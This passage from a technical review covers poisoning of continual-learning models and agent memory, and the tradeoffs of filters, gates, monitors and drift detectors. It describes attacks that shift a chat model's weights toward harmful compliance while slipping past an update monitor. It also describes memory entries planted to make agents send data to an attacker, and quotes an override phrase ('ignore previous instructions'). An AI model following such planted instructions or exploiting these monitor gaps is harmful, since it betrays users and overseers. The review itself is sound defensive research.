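The gate added little to the results. On medical questions, the score for overlap with reference answers rose from 0.127 for the original Llama 3 model to 0.233 when the model learned from every question, and to 0.237 with the gate. Across four fields, the gate improved the score by between 0.6% and 5.1% over learning from everything, and it skipped only 228 of 5,000 updates. In another test, where the model updated itself once every 100 questions while answering them, the gate skipped 70% of the updates because later questions became more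 predictable as the model adapted. The gate's clearest benefit is therefore saving computation, and an operator who turned it off for safety would lose little accuracy on these tests.

### What remains when a filter follows the gate

Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and $\tau$ to 3, a perplexity of about 20. They tried thresholds from 2 to 6, and 3 gave the best results in three of the four fields. They set no upper limit on $s$. Suppose an operator worried about poison adds an anomaly filter that rejects every message with $s$ above 4.5, a perplexity of about 90.

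| Log-perplexity $s$ | Weight from the gate | Filter at 4.5 | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | passes | 0 |
| 3.5 | $0.1\,e^{0.5}\approx 0.165$ | passes | 0.165 |
| 4.4 | $0.1\,e^{1.4}\approx 0.41$ | passes | 0.41 |
| 5 | $0.1\,e^{2}\approx 0.74$ | rejects | 0 |

The message at 5 would have had the greatest weight in the update, but now it has none. The model learns only from messages between 3 and 4.5.

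Loosening the filter is risky because the gate gives the newly admitted messages the largest weights. If the operator raises the limit from 4.5 to 6, a message at 6 gets a weight of about 2, twelve times the weight of a message at 3.5. Each point of log-perplexity added to the limit multiplies the largest possible weight by about 2.7. These figures describe relative influence rather than exact changes to the model, since Hu and colleagues train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step according to the recent size of the gradients.

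The score is also an average over all the tokens in a message, which can hide a surprising fact. The clinic's new telephone number had a loss of 6.9, against 0.02 for the old one. Suppose the number is one token in a message of twenty, and the other nineteen have an average loss of 2.4. The message scores about 2.6 with the new number and 2.3 with the old one. Both scores are below the threshold for learning, so the model learns from neither message, and the filter rejects neither. A message full of unfamiliar drug names might score 4 and enter the update with a weight of 0.27. Whether a message scores between the two thresholds depends mainly on how it is written. An attacker can choose the wording to get a score in that range, but a patient with real news doesn't know that the wording matters.

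### Safeguards on a model that learns during a conversation

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, tested what happens when a chat service uses this rule to learn from its users. The service updates an adapter after each message. In the attack they studied, a user sends a series of messages that shift the model's weights to make it more likely to comply with a harmful request. The service discards the adapter when the conversation ends, so the attack affects only the attacker's own conversation. This is a narrower threat than the clinic fraud, in which the poison reaches other people.

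They ran 100 such conversations on each of four openly available models, using the same messages with and without updates. Updating raised the attack's success rate by an average of 13 percentage points when the attacker got one answer, and by 22 points when the attacker could pick the best of ten. Most of the increase disappeared when the service answered the same messages but learned from unrelated text instead.

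The gate did not help. When Feng and colleagues raised its threshold from 0 to 3, success rates changed by no more than four points. The gate selects messages that the model predicts poorly, and almost all of the attacker's messages fit that description, so even at a threshold of 3 it skipped at most 2% of them on any model.

Feng and colleagues also adapted an existing monitor, which checks the model after an update instead of checking the incoming message. The monitor uses a fixed set of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. It measures how much the update lowers the perplexity of those answers, then divides the average drop by how much the drop varies across the set. A high score means the model has become consistently more likely to give harmful answers. They tested the monitor on one of the four models, Qwen3-8B, using the attack conversations and 400 conversations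 from real chat logs.

| Safeguard | Attack conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of each update, published threshold | 80% | 81% |
| Same monitor, recalibrated to at most 2% false alarms | 0% | 0% |
| Same monitor, recalibrated to at most 10% false alarms | 12% | 3% |
| Screening the content of each message | 100% | not reported |

In the first row, the monitor raised an alarm if any of eleven updates crossed the threshold. It was as likely to do so for an ordinary conversation as for an attack, so the alarm didn't help the operator tell them apart. Checking eleven updates also made false alarms more likely. The published threshold came from a different kind of training, so Feng and colleagues reset it using half of the conversations and tested it on the other half. The stricter setting flagged nothing.

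At the looser setting, the monitor showed a small difference, flagging 6 of 50 attacks and 6 of 200 ordinary conversations. If ten in every thousand conversations were attacks, an operator using this setting would catch about one attack and investigate about thirty innocent users. When the monitor compared the model only at the start and end of a conversation, it flagged none of the 100 attacks at the published threshold, including the 73 that succeeded.

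Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to how narrow the damage was. They asked the updated model for harmful content without showing it the earlier conversation. It complied with 8% of the requests that its own conversation had been leading up to, but with 2.1% of the requests from other conversations. The original model complied with 1%. A monitor that looks for a general shift towards harmful answers would miss a change this narrow.

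Screening the content worked much better. A separate safety model, Qwen3Guard, read each message on its own and ended the conversation at the first one it classified as unsafe. It stopped all 100 attacks before the final request. On average, the first message it flagged was the sixth or seventh, so a service that screened each message just before learning from it would already have learned from five or six earlier messages.

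Feng and colleagues had 400 ordinary conversations but don't report how the screen performs on them, so its effect on honest users is unknown. Even a low error rate on single messages would matter, because the screen can end a conversation at any of eleven points. If each harmless message had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the screen would end about 10% of harmless conversations. At 5%, it would end about 43%.

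The screen is designed only to recognise harmful requests. Two other attacks, whose earlier messages avoided openly harmful content, gained no consistent advantage from the updates, which suggests that the screen covers much of this threat. However, it would not catch false information such as a wrong telephone number.

### Asking, waiting or leaving the weights alone

*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) describes a system that uses a surprise score to decide whether a model should answer, rather than to trigger an immediate update. The system stores what it learns in a memory outside the main model, whose weights stay frozen. A separate detector compares each input with the stored concepts and produces a novelty score. Below 0.35, the model answers confidently. Between 0.35 and 0.65, it answers but flags its uncertainty. Above 0.65, it declines to identify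 the object, asks the user to explain it, and stores the explanation.

Mouchon tested whether the detector could distinguish concepts the system had been taught from new ones, using eight random samples of fifteen taught and fifteen new concepts. The detector's average AUC was 0.966, compared with 0.618 for the model's own stated confidence. A measure based on the probabilities behind the model's answers scored 0.292, worse than guessing, because the model was as confident about invented concepts as about real ones. These results support using a separate detector, though the test was small. There is weaker evidence that the option to decline changes behaviour, since the unmodified model also declined to identify every unknown object in Mouchon's test.

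The detector needed careful calibration. Before Mouchon adjusted its scale, a new image scored 0.39, in the middle range, and the model began to make things up. Mouchon has not tested how the gate behaves when the data that defines "familiar" changes.

The system declines to answer when it lacks knowledge, but it accepts a single explanation from one user and instructs the model to prefer it to the model's existing knowledge. In Mouchon's example, a user gives the height of Mont Blanc as 4,806 metres, and this stored correction overrides the 4,810 metres favoured by the model's training. A fraudster could answer the system's question as easily as a patient, and Mouchon reports no test with a user who gave a deliberately false explanation.

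The system in Mouchon and Lainault's *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026) can postpone learning. Diarization means working out who is speaking at each moment of a recording. The system assigns a familiar voice to a known speaker and creates a new speaker for a very unfamiliar one. If the voice falls in between, it holds the segment back. Every 60 seconds it regroups all the speech so far and decides who spoke in the held segments. It stores the voices in a temporary memory that it erases after the meeting, and no weights change.

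The system mistook a known speaker for a new one in about one decision in a thousand. Holding segments back did not improve the final transcript. The error rate on meetings was 18.1% with the option to wait and 17.1% without it, and on broadcasts it was 8.0% with it and 7.7% without it. Mouchon and Lainault consider these differences too small to interpret, since they tested three meetings and five broadcast sessions. They think regrouping all the speech already resolved the uncertain cases. When they kept the option to wait but removed the regrouping, the error rate on broadcasts rose to 11.1%, above the 9.9% of a simple system with one threshold, because the segments held back were never settled. An operator who holds back surprising messages would face the same problem unless later evidence arrives and the system uses it.

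Han (2026), in *EVAF*, applies a similar caution to a model's weights. The system updates an adapter only when an input is both surprising and emotionally charged, a property that Han calls valence and measures with a separate classifier or a simple rule. The probability of an update is

$$P_{\text{write}}=\sigma\big(k_v(V-\tau_v)\big)\cdot\sigma\big(k_s(S-\tau_s)\big)$$

where $V$ is the valence, $S$ is the surprise, $\tau_v$ and $\tau_s$ are their thresholds, $k_v$ and $k_s$ set how sharply the probability rises around them, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the surprise term is 0.95 but the valence term is 0.1, the probability is less than 0.1. The system usually updated the weights on between three and eight of 210 turns, and let the rest go.

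Han tested the design on four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. In the main run, each of the 22 updates lowered the model's surprise at the material it had just learned and at older material that Han mixed into the training. Updating on every turn produced shallower learning. These tests show that a model can learn from selective updates, but not that the system selects the right inputs. A simple lookup store was better at recalling exact facts, which Han expected because the design is meant to shape an assistant's personality over a long history. A plain, true message with a clinic's new phone number would probably fail the valence test, while an angry or frightened message would have a better chance of changing the weights, whether or not its sender was honest.

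## How often do filters reject honest data, and what changes when the world does?

Feng and colleagues do not report how their content screen affects honest users, and this omission is common. Bhowmik (2026) observes in *The Price of Safety* that most papers on defences for agent memory report how often attacks succeed, but few report a defence's downsides when nobody is attacking. Nearly all the data a filter handles is honest, so those downsides are present all the time.

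Suppose a system receives 100,000 candidate examples, 100 of them poisoned, and its filter catches 95% of the poisoned examples but also rejects 1% of the honest ones. It removes 95 poisoned examples and 999 honest ones, so about 91% of what it removes is honest. Catching all 100 poisoned examples would hardly change this share, because the filter would still reject 999 honest ones.

If those 999 examples were a random sample, the model would lose little, because the other 98,901 would contain much the same information. But an anomaly filter rejects unusual examples. Suppose 2% of the honest data is novel, and the filter rejects 30% of the novel examples and 0.4% of the rest.

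| Honest data | Examples | Rejected | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 1,998 | 599 | 30% |
| Everything else | 97,902 | 392 | 0.4% |
| Total | 99,900 | 991 | 1.0% |

The average is still 1%, but the model has lost almost a third of the novel examples. If those examples come mainly from one group of users, that group also bears most of the loss.

The average false positive rate $r$ combines the rate for novel examples and the rate for all others:

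$$r=\pi\,r_{\text{novel}}+(1-\pi)\,r_{\text{other}}$$

If $\pi$ is the share of honest data that is novel, $r_{\text{novel}}$ can be as high as $r/\pi$. With $r$ at 1% and $\pi$ at 2%, the filter could be rejecting half of the novel examples. If only 1% of the honest data is novel, it could be rejecting all of them. The rarer novel data is, the less the overall rejection rate $r$ limits $r_{\text{novel}}$. To measure $r_{\text{novel}}$, an operator has to test the filter on honest examples that they already know to be novel.

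### Memory filters on ordinary conversation

Bhowmik measured false positives on an agent that stores memories in a database and leaves its weights unchanged. The test used the first 150 turns of five long conversations from LoCoMo, a public collection of dialogues with questions about their content. The conversations contained no poisoned data, so every rejection was a false positive. Bhowmik ran each defence three times and compared the agent's answers with those of an undefended agent.

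| Defence | What it does | Rejections | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | Blocks turns with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 |
| Provenance check | Blocks turns that did not come from the user | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 |
| Anomaly detection | Asks a language model whether each turn is suspicious | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | +4.7 |
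| Reranker | Asks a language model whether to trust each memory the agent retrieves | 169 of 7,650 judgments (2.2%) | +0.6 |

The provenance check could not have rejected anything, because LoCoMo does not record where each turn came from and the check treated every turn as coming from the user.

The 0.4% rate for anomaly detection is based on only three blocked turns out of 750, because the detector blocked the same three in all three runs. If turns are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.2%.

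The reranker made more mistakes and repeated them. For each question, the agent retrieves the ten most similar memories, and the reranker judges each one without access to the question or the turn the memory came from. The same memory can come up for several questions, and each memory the reranker dropped was dropped 2.4 times on average. As a result, 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory, although the reranker rejected only 2.2% of the memories it judged.

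An outside annotator examined 50 of these rejections without knowing how they had affected the answers. The annotator was unsure about four, and Bhowmik settled those. Only two of the 50 rejections had any justification in the memory's content. Of the other 48 rejected memories, 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of those cases the agent answered correctly without the reranker and wrongly with it.

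Overall accuracy did not fall detectably. The 95% interval for the reranker's effect runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8, so the study could have missed a loss of a point or two. An earlier version reported a loss of 4.4 points, but Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from comparing two different language models. In other settings the loss can be much larger. Bhowmik cites a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

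Anomaly detection seemed to improve accuracy by 4.7 points, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit. Blocking a turn changes what the agent extracts from later turns. In one conversation, after the detector blocked a single turn, only 31% of the agent's answers matched the undefended agent's word for word. Accuracy also moved by nine points in one conversation under the provenance check, even though that check never rejected anything. A model that updates its weights could show similar effects, since each rejection changes the starting point for later updates.

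We can learn little from these results about how often filters reject novel data. The conversations are ordinary talk, and Bhowmik did not mark which turns contained something new. If 15 of the 750 turns (2%) had been novel, the three blocked turns could have been a fifth of them or none of them, and the reported rate would have been 0.4% either way.

### Honest work that resembles an attack

A better test set would include honest examples that are hard to tell from attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a paper on software that searches computer logs for intruders, argues that false positives in practice are rarely random and come from legitimate work that looks like an attack. Its generator of simulated logs therefore adds labelled examples, such as an engineer using emergency access during an outage. The generator can also add an honest change, such as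 a service launch, a reorganisation or a holiday, while keeping all the original events, so a tester can see how many extra false alarms the change causes. A system that learns from its users could be tested the same way, with labelled news mixed into ordinary messages.

A detector in Leong (2026), *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, failed because honest activity looked like the attacks. In these attacks, an attacker plants an entry in an agent's memory telling it to send information to an address the attacker controls. To comply, the agent has to look up the entry and then send an email, so the detector searches the log of the agent's actions for a lookup followed by an email. In all 289 successful attacks where the agent could get the address only through a logged lookup, the lookup came before the email.

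Honest agents do the same thing when they look up a fact before writing to someone. In an experiment with 13 models and 4,160 sessions, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of benign sessions. If ten of every thousand sessions were attacks, the detector would flag about 245 of the 990 honest ones even at the lowest rate. Leong calculates that at most 3.85% of the alarms, or about one in 26, would then be real attacks.

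Leong also tried checking the recipient, but this flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to people outside the organisation. Requiring both an outside recipient and the lookup pattern still flagged 45%. Leong had earlier recommended the lookup pattern as a first-stage filter and has withdrawn that advice. The false positive rates depend heavily on the test, which used tasks that gave agents a reason to consult their memory, and would be lower for an agent that seldom does so. Feng and colleagues' monitor used a different kind of evidence and flagged ordinary chats as often as attacks.

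In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that screens memories before an agent stores them, whereas the detector in Leong's study monitors how an agent uses them. Their agent answers questions from hospital records and stores past questions, with the code that answered them, as examples for later use. The filter gives each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1, based on whether the code is safe and relevant, whether the answer is right, and whether the wording resembles known poison.

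When GPT-4o-mini served as both the agent and the judge, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, and none scored above 0.4. Sunil and colleagues report that the rejected candidates included benign ones, so the agent was safe only because it stored nothing. When Gemini 2.0 Flash took both roles, the filter stored 82 of 151 candidates with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those 82 were poison. The test was built around 101 poisoned queries, so these results don't give false positive rates for normal use.

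The poison in this study was false news that one patient's records had moved to another patient's number, with an instruction for the agent to stop using the old number. A hospital that merged duplicate records might send a notice in almost the same words. A filter that rejects this wording would reject the honest notice too.

An agent's existing memories can also block a change without any filter. When Sunil and colleagues ran the attack on an agent with an empty memory, GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answer 62% of the time. When they gave the agent six honest memories, two of them about the same patient, the attack's success rate fell to about 7%. The agent retrieves the three stored questions worded most like the new one, and older honest questions crowded out the false notice. When the agent retrieved ten memories, the rate rose to 38%. Sunil and colleagues see this crowding as a natural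 defence for systems with a long history. It would presumably also work against a true notice that a patient's number had changed, especially in systems with a longer history.

### A fixed threshold when the honest data moves

Honest data changes for many reasons. Amalapuram, Channappayya and Tamma (2023), in *Augmented Memory Replay-based Continual Learning Approaches for Network Intrusion Detection*, say that normal network traffic changes because of software updates, patches, new devices and new protocols. They add that a detector trained only on normal traffic can cope with new kinds of attack but may perform much worse when normal traffic changes.

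The reason lies in how operators set thresholds. An operator might choose a threshold that rejects 1% of last month's honest data and keep it. Suppose, for illustration, that honest anomaly scores follow a bell curve. If the world changes and all the scores rise, the same threshold rejects far more:

| Rise in honest scores | Threshold set to reject 1% | Threshold set to reject 5% |
|---|---|---|
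| None | 1% | 5% |
| One standard deviation | 9% | 26% |
| Two standard deviations | 37% | 64% |

The 1% threshold always rejects less honest data than the 5% threshold, but its rejection rate grows by a larger factor when the data changes. An operator who chose the 1% threshold to protect honest users would miss their planned rate by a larger factor.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports the same pattern for its detector of images altered to fool a classifier. Its tests added random noise to honest images and kept only those that the classifier still labelled as before. With noise of up to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, the detector rejected close to the intended share of honest images. With 32 steps, a threshold meant to reject 1% of honest images rejected 12.4%, and one meant to reject 5% rejected 17.5%.

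A change in the kind of text can have a similar effect on language models. The detector in *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for inputs that trigger a backdoor by measuring how often a language model accepts words that another model proposes. The average acceptance rate was about 0.83 on honest school mathematics problems, but about 0.68 on honest requests to summarise news articles, because a summary can continue in many reasonable ways. A trigger pushes the rate far lower. If an operator had set the alarm at 0.70 after testing only on mathematics, an honest summary request with an average acceptance rate would have set it off.

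The detector could still tell triggered summaries from honest ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.874. *SpecGuard* concludes that a change in the input makes the old threshold unsuitable but leaves the signal intact. A service that knows what kinds of request it receives can therefore set a threshold for each kind. This is harder for a continual learner, because resetting the threshold after a change requires recent data that the operator knows to be honest, and the filter is supposed to check that same recent data.

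*USAD* (2026) offers evidence that honest change need not cause many false alarms. Its detector compares a batch of images with a reference set. In the test, the honest change was a newer collection of photographs of the same ten kinds of object, and the attack was a set of deliberately altered photographs. The detector flagged fewer than 10% of the honest batches and all of the altered ones. But the honest change was mild, and a whole batch gives the detector more evidence than a single message would. All three of these papers test detectors that look for manipulated inputs when a model is used, not filters on training data. They show what happens to a threshold when honest inputs change, but they cannot show how often a training filter would reject honest news.

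An operator can avoid a sudden rise in rejections by removing a fixed share of the data, as Koh and colleagues did with their 5% cut. In the earlier example, a 1% cut always removes 1,000 of the 100,000 messages. If 2,000 honest messages are novel and score highest, the cut removes half of them. After a major change, 10,000 messages might be novel, and the cut could remove at most a tenth of them. A fixed share therefore limits the loss after a large change, but it can remove a larger proportion of the novel messages after a small one, such as one clinic's new telephone number.

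### Systems that look for change

Some systems treat a change in the data, called concept drift, as a reason to learn. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes the usual design, in which a drift detector runs beside a classifier and compares recent data with older data. The Drift Detection Method, for example, watches the classifier's error rate, since rising errors suggest that the world no longer matches what the classifier learned. Another detector, ADWIN, keeps two windows of data and raises an alarm when their averages differ by more than a threshold.

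Many detectors have two levels of alarm. At the warning level, the system starts saving recent examples and training a new classifier on them in the background. At the drift level, the new classifier replaces the old one. A false alarm can therefore cause an unnecessary replacement, while a missed change leaves an outdated classifier in use.

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish real drift, in which the right answers change, from virtual drift, in which only the inputs change. If a clinic gets a new phone number, the drift is real. If more patients ask about flu vaccinations in autumn, the drift is virtual. Virtual drift can still cause false alarms. Drift can also be sudden or gradual. The clinic might switch numbers overnight, or it might answer both numbers for two months while patients report one or the other. During a gradual change, honest users contradict each other, as they would if some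 were lying.

Drift detectors can raise alarms even when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a census dataset. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. The population stability index, an industry standard that sorts values into bins and compares how full the bins are, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each batch held 50 records. With 150 records, it did so on 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. The index needs 200 records a day to avoid frequent false alarms, so it is of no use to a clinic that receives twelve messages a day.

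Other detectors gave fewer false alarms. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the overall shape of two sets of values, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. The test detected up to 90% of the drift days when Singh shifted the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years. Maximum mean discrepancy, another method, also gave few false alarms but detected almost none of the shifts. Singh writes that stricter thresholds, corrected for the number of tests, cut false alarms substantially, but the detailed counts are identical with and without the correction.

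An outlier filter removes a cluster of unusual examples, while a drift detector triggers retraining in response to the same cluster. If a system runs the filter first, the change may never reach the detector. If it runs the detector first, an attacker can trigger retraining by sending enough unusual examples.

### Faked changes and blocked ones

Korycki and Krawczyk describe three ways an attacker can exploit a system that adapts to change. In one, the attacker sends a coherent set of false data while nothing is changing, which can make the system adapt to a change that never happened. In the clinic fraud, that would be a wave of messages about a new number when the old one still works.

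An attacker can also send poison during a real change, to slow or stop the system's adaptation. Messages repeating the old number could cancel out the patients' reports of the new one. An outlier filter could help the attacker by accepting the familiar old number and removing the true reports.

The third harm arises in systems that ask experts to check uncertain examples. Poisoned examples look new and informative, so the system sends them for checking. Even if the expert spots every fake, the checking takes time and money, and honest novel examples may wait longer for a decision.

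Korycki and Krawczyk's taxonomy divides attacks by how the attacker builds the poison. In an instance-based attack, the poisoned examples are independent of one another, such as real examples with wrong labels. According to the paper, they will not set off a false drift alarm, but they can slow adaptation to a real change. In a concept-based attack, the poisoned examples form a consistent pattern, as data from a real change would. These attacks can fake a change or block adaptation to a real one, and methods that look for outliers miss them.

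They tested both kinds on 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million examples, six of them artificial and six from areas such as network security and physics. For the instance-based attack, they gave between 5% and 25% of the examples a wrong label at random. For the concept-based attack, they inserted between 10 and 100 artificial patterns of 250 examples each. The largest concept-based attack added 25,000 examples, equal to 2.5% of the smallest stream and about 0.3% of the largest.

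Five existing detectors each controlled when the same kind of classifier updated. With 5% or 10% of the labels wrong, the classifier lost some accuracy but remained usable. As the share of wrong labels rose, all five detectors began to fail. The concept-based attacks did more harm with much less poison, and under the heaviest of them all five detectors left the classifier performing worse than random guessing.

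Korycki and Krawczyk also built their own detector, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. They added two protections. One reduces the influence of examples with extreme errors during training, and the other models noise and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

The table gives Korycki and Krawczyk's robustness score for their detector and for the best of the five others, averaged here over the 12 streams. Their formula defines the score as a loss, but they rank higher scores as better, so it is safest to read the figures as a ranking. In the rows with few labels, the system knew the correct class for only 5% to 30% of the examples.

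| Attack | Labels | Best existing detector | Their detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-based | All | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Instance-based | Few | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Concept-based | All | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Concept-based | Few | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Their detector scored best on all 12 streams in every condition. When they removed the protections one at a time, limiting extreme errors mattered more against instance-based attacks, and the noise model mattered more against concept-based attacks.

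The experiments give good evidence that ordinary drift detectors are easy to fool, since even crude attacks defeated them. The evidence that the new detector can separate real change from false change is weaker. The attackers flipped labels at random or inserted computer-generated patterns, and did not try to imitate a plausible change or adapt to the detector. Korycki and Krawczyk also judged detectors by the classifier's accuracy and did not report how many real changes each detector missed.

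Their defenses might also reject honest new data. They explain that limiting the influence of extreme examples works by screening out those that differ greatly from the core of their class. A group of 250 honest users with a new need could look much like one of the inserted patterns.

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish real changes from attacks by assuming that a real change becomes more and more common in the stream, while an attack comes in bursts and makes up a small part of the data. This assumption is reasonable for a change that affects everybody, but it fails for one that affects few people, such as the clinic's new number, which may never account for more than a dozen messages a night. An attacker could also gradually increase the amount of poisoned data to imitate a real change.

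A system that waits until new data is plentiful can also fail to use it when it is most useful. Korycki and Krawczyk mention the COVID-19 pandemic as a case in which models needed daily updates. They write that any new confirmed data was extremely valuable because the disease was new and confirmed information was scarce.

Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, study detectors of network intrusions and Android malware, which operators retrain regularly because software and attacks change. Their method adds random noise to an example at several strengths and measures how much the model's output changes. If the example contains a backdoor trigger, noise can break it and change the model's classification. They expect the output to change most for poisoned examples, less for honest examples that are merely new, and least for familiar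 ones. The noise must be the right strength, because too little leaves the trigger working and too much disturbs honest examples as well.

Yudin and colleagues describe their preliminary results as strong signals for telling attacks from drift, and they found that methods designed for only one of the two did not detect the other. But their method assumes the model has already learned the backdoor, since otherwise there is no trigger response for the noise to disrupt. It could help an operator clean up before the next retraining, but it could not stop the first poisoned examples from getting in. The clinic fraud has no trigger, so noise would probably affect a message with the false number much as it would affect one with the true number.

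## Whose data is most likely to be mistaken for an attack?

Filters that remove unusual data are most likely to reject honest users from rare groups, whose data makes up a small share of the whole. A group may be rare because few people speak its language, have its illness or use a service the way it does. A clinic's new telephone number stops looking unusual once enough people have repeated it, but a rare group's data can keep looking unusual even when nothing has changed.

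### A reference fitted mostly to the majority

A filter compares each example with a model of normal data, which operators usually build from everybody's data together. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) explains how minimising average loss over pooled data can neglect small groups. A group that supplies 10% of the data has only 10% of the weight in the average, so a model can do badly on that group with little effect on its average loss. The paper gives the example of speech recognizers, which have high overall accuracy but make systematically more errors on minority accents.

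In one of their examples, one group of users has data at −1, another has data at 1, and the model is a single number. The loss is the squared distance from that number. If the groups are the same size, the best number is 0, which gives both the same loss. If 90% of the users are at −1, the best number moves to −0.8. The loss is then 0.04 for the majority and 3.24 for the minority, 81 times as much, while the average is 0.36.

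An L2 filter would also use −0.8 as its centre. The minority lies 1.8 away from it and the majority 0.2, so a filter that removes the most distant 5% of the data removes only minority points and discards half of them. Real groups overlap, so real filters separate them less cleanly. Ten times as much data would leave the centre at −0.8, because the centre depends on the groups' shares of the data, not their sizes. A vetted reference set stops an attacker from moving the centre, but it doesn't help a rare group that is just as rare in the vetted data.

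### Opposite uses of high loss

Some training methods give an example more weight when its loss is high, taking this as a sign that the model is neglecting somebody, while others discard the example on the assumption that it is faulty. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) observe in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* that the two approaches are direct opposites.

Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a method of the protective kind, based on distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a model for the worst mixture of users that could plausibly arise from the data. It doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. In practice it minimises the average of

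$$[\ell(\theta;z)-\eta]_+^2$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on example $z$ and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. Examples with a loss below $\eta$ drop out, and the rest count for more the further they lie above it. A trimmed-loss method instead ignores the examples with the highest losses. The table shows how strongly four messages would push on the weights if $\eta$ were 1 and the trimming method cut at a loss of 2.

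| Message | Loss | Ordinary training | DRO | Trimmed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar request | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly unusual request | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest request in a rare dialect | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Fraudster's message | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Both methods use only the loss, so neither can treat the last two messages differently. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can easily create high-loss data that resembles a minority group, and they left open whether any method could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to such data.

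### Outliers and the methods that protect rare groups

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much outliers disturb DRO. They trained on 5,049 records from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and measured accuracy separately for white people, people of other races, men and women. DRO did worse than ordinary training, even for the group with the lowest accuracy, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training.

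They then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 records with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 records were gone. DRO was stable and accurate on the remaining data. When they reversed 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ordinary training performed only slightly worse, but DRO performed much worse. The cleaning step removed a fifth of the records based only on their loss, so some of them may have been accurate records of people whom the model predicted badly. The experiment shows that high-loss records interfere with DRO, but it doesn't show that those records were errors.

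Their remedy, DORO, ranks the examples by loss at each training step, ignores the top few, and applies DRO to the rest. In one version, with a batch of 1,000 examples, an outlier share of 1% and a target group size of 10%, it skips the 10 examples with the highest losses and trains on the next 99. A surprise gate followed by a perplexity filter leaves a similar band of examples. The table gives this version of DORO's accuracy on the worst-served group, averaged over several runs.

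| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA, blond hair in photographs | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO beat DRO on every dataset, though the gain on COMPAS was under a point and the margins of error overlapped on CivilComments. Protecting the worst-served group with DRO also lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95% to 83%.

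DORO works if outliers have higher losses than rare groups and the operator guesses the share of outliers well. On CelebA the best guess was about 0.5%, and accuracy on the worst group fell when the guess was too high. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the images, so discarding the 1% with the highest losses could remove the whole group. Zeng and colleagues object that rare groups can easily have higher losses than outliers, in which case DORO discards the groups it is meant to protect.

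Zhai and colleagues also chose their final models using validation data labeled by group. They describe the choice as very hard without those labels, and Zeng and colleagues point out that without them DORO failed to improve on ordinary training. An operator learning from anonymous users would rarely have such labels. DORO does suit continual learning in one respect, because it works on data that arrives over time, whereas the repeated cleaning needs the whole dataset at once.

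In *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) calls the record of reweighting and DRO mixed and cites a large study in which reweighting did no better than well-tuned ordinary training on most real datasets. One reason is sensitivity to outliers. Another is that a large model trained until it fits every example can end up with the same parameters whether or not some examples counted for more. Zhai demonstrates this with a simple model and six images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Three methods that weighted the images differently produced the same model.

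That result holds only if every example keeps some weight, because deleting an example changes the outcome. So when a model trains to a perfect fit, giving a rare group extra weight may achieve nothing, while filtering out its examples still has its full effect. A nightly update would probably stop well before a perfect fit, so extra weight could matter more there.

### Telling a group from an outlier by its gradient

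Zeng and colleagues looked for a signal that separates rare groups from outliers better than the loss does. They used each example's gradient, the correction that the example would make to the weights. For logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives a probability $\sigma(w^\top x+b)$ that an example with features $x$ belongs to class 1, the gradient is

$$\big(\sigma(w^\top x+b)-y\big)\begin{bmatrix}x\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

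where $y$ is the correct class, 0 or 1. The bracket on the left is the model's error, so the gradients of well-served examples gather near zero, whatever their features are. If the model gives the right class a probability of only 0.1, the gradient keeps nine-tenths of the features' size. Members of a badly served group tend to need similar corrections, so they form a cluster of their own, while a mislabelled or damaged example usually needs a correction unlike anyone else's.

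The GraSP method finds clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense areas and marks isolated points as outliers. GraSP discards the outliers and then trains the model to reduce the highest average loss among the remaining groups.

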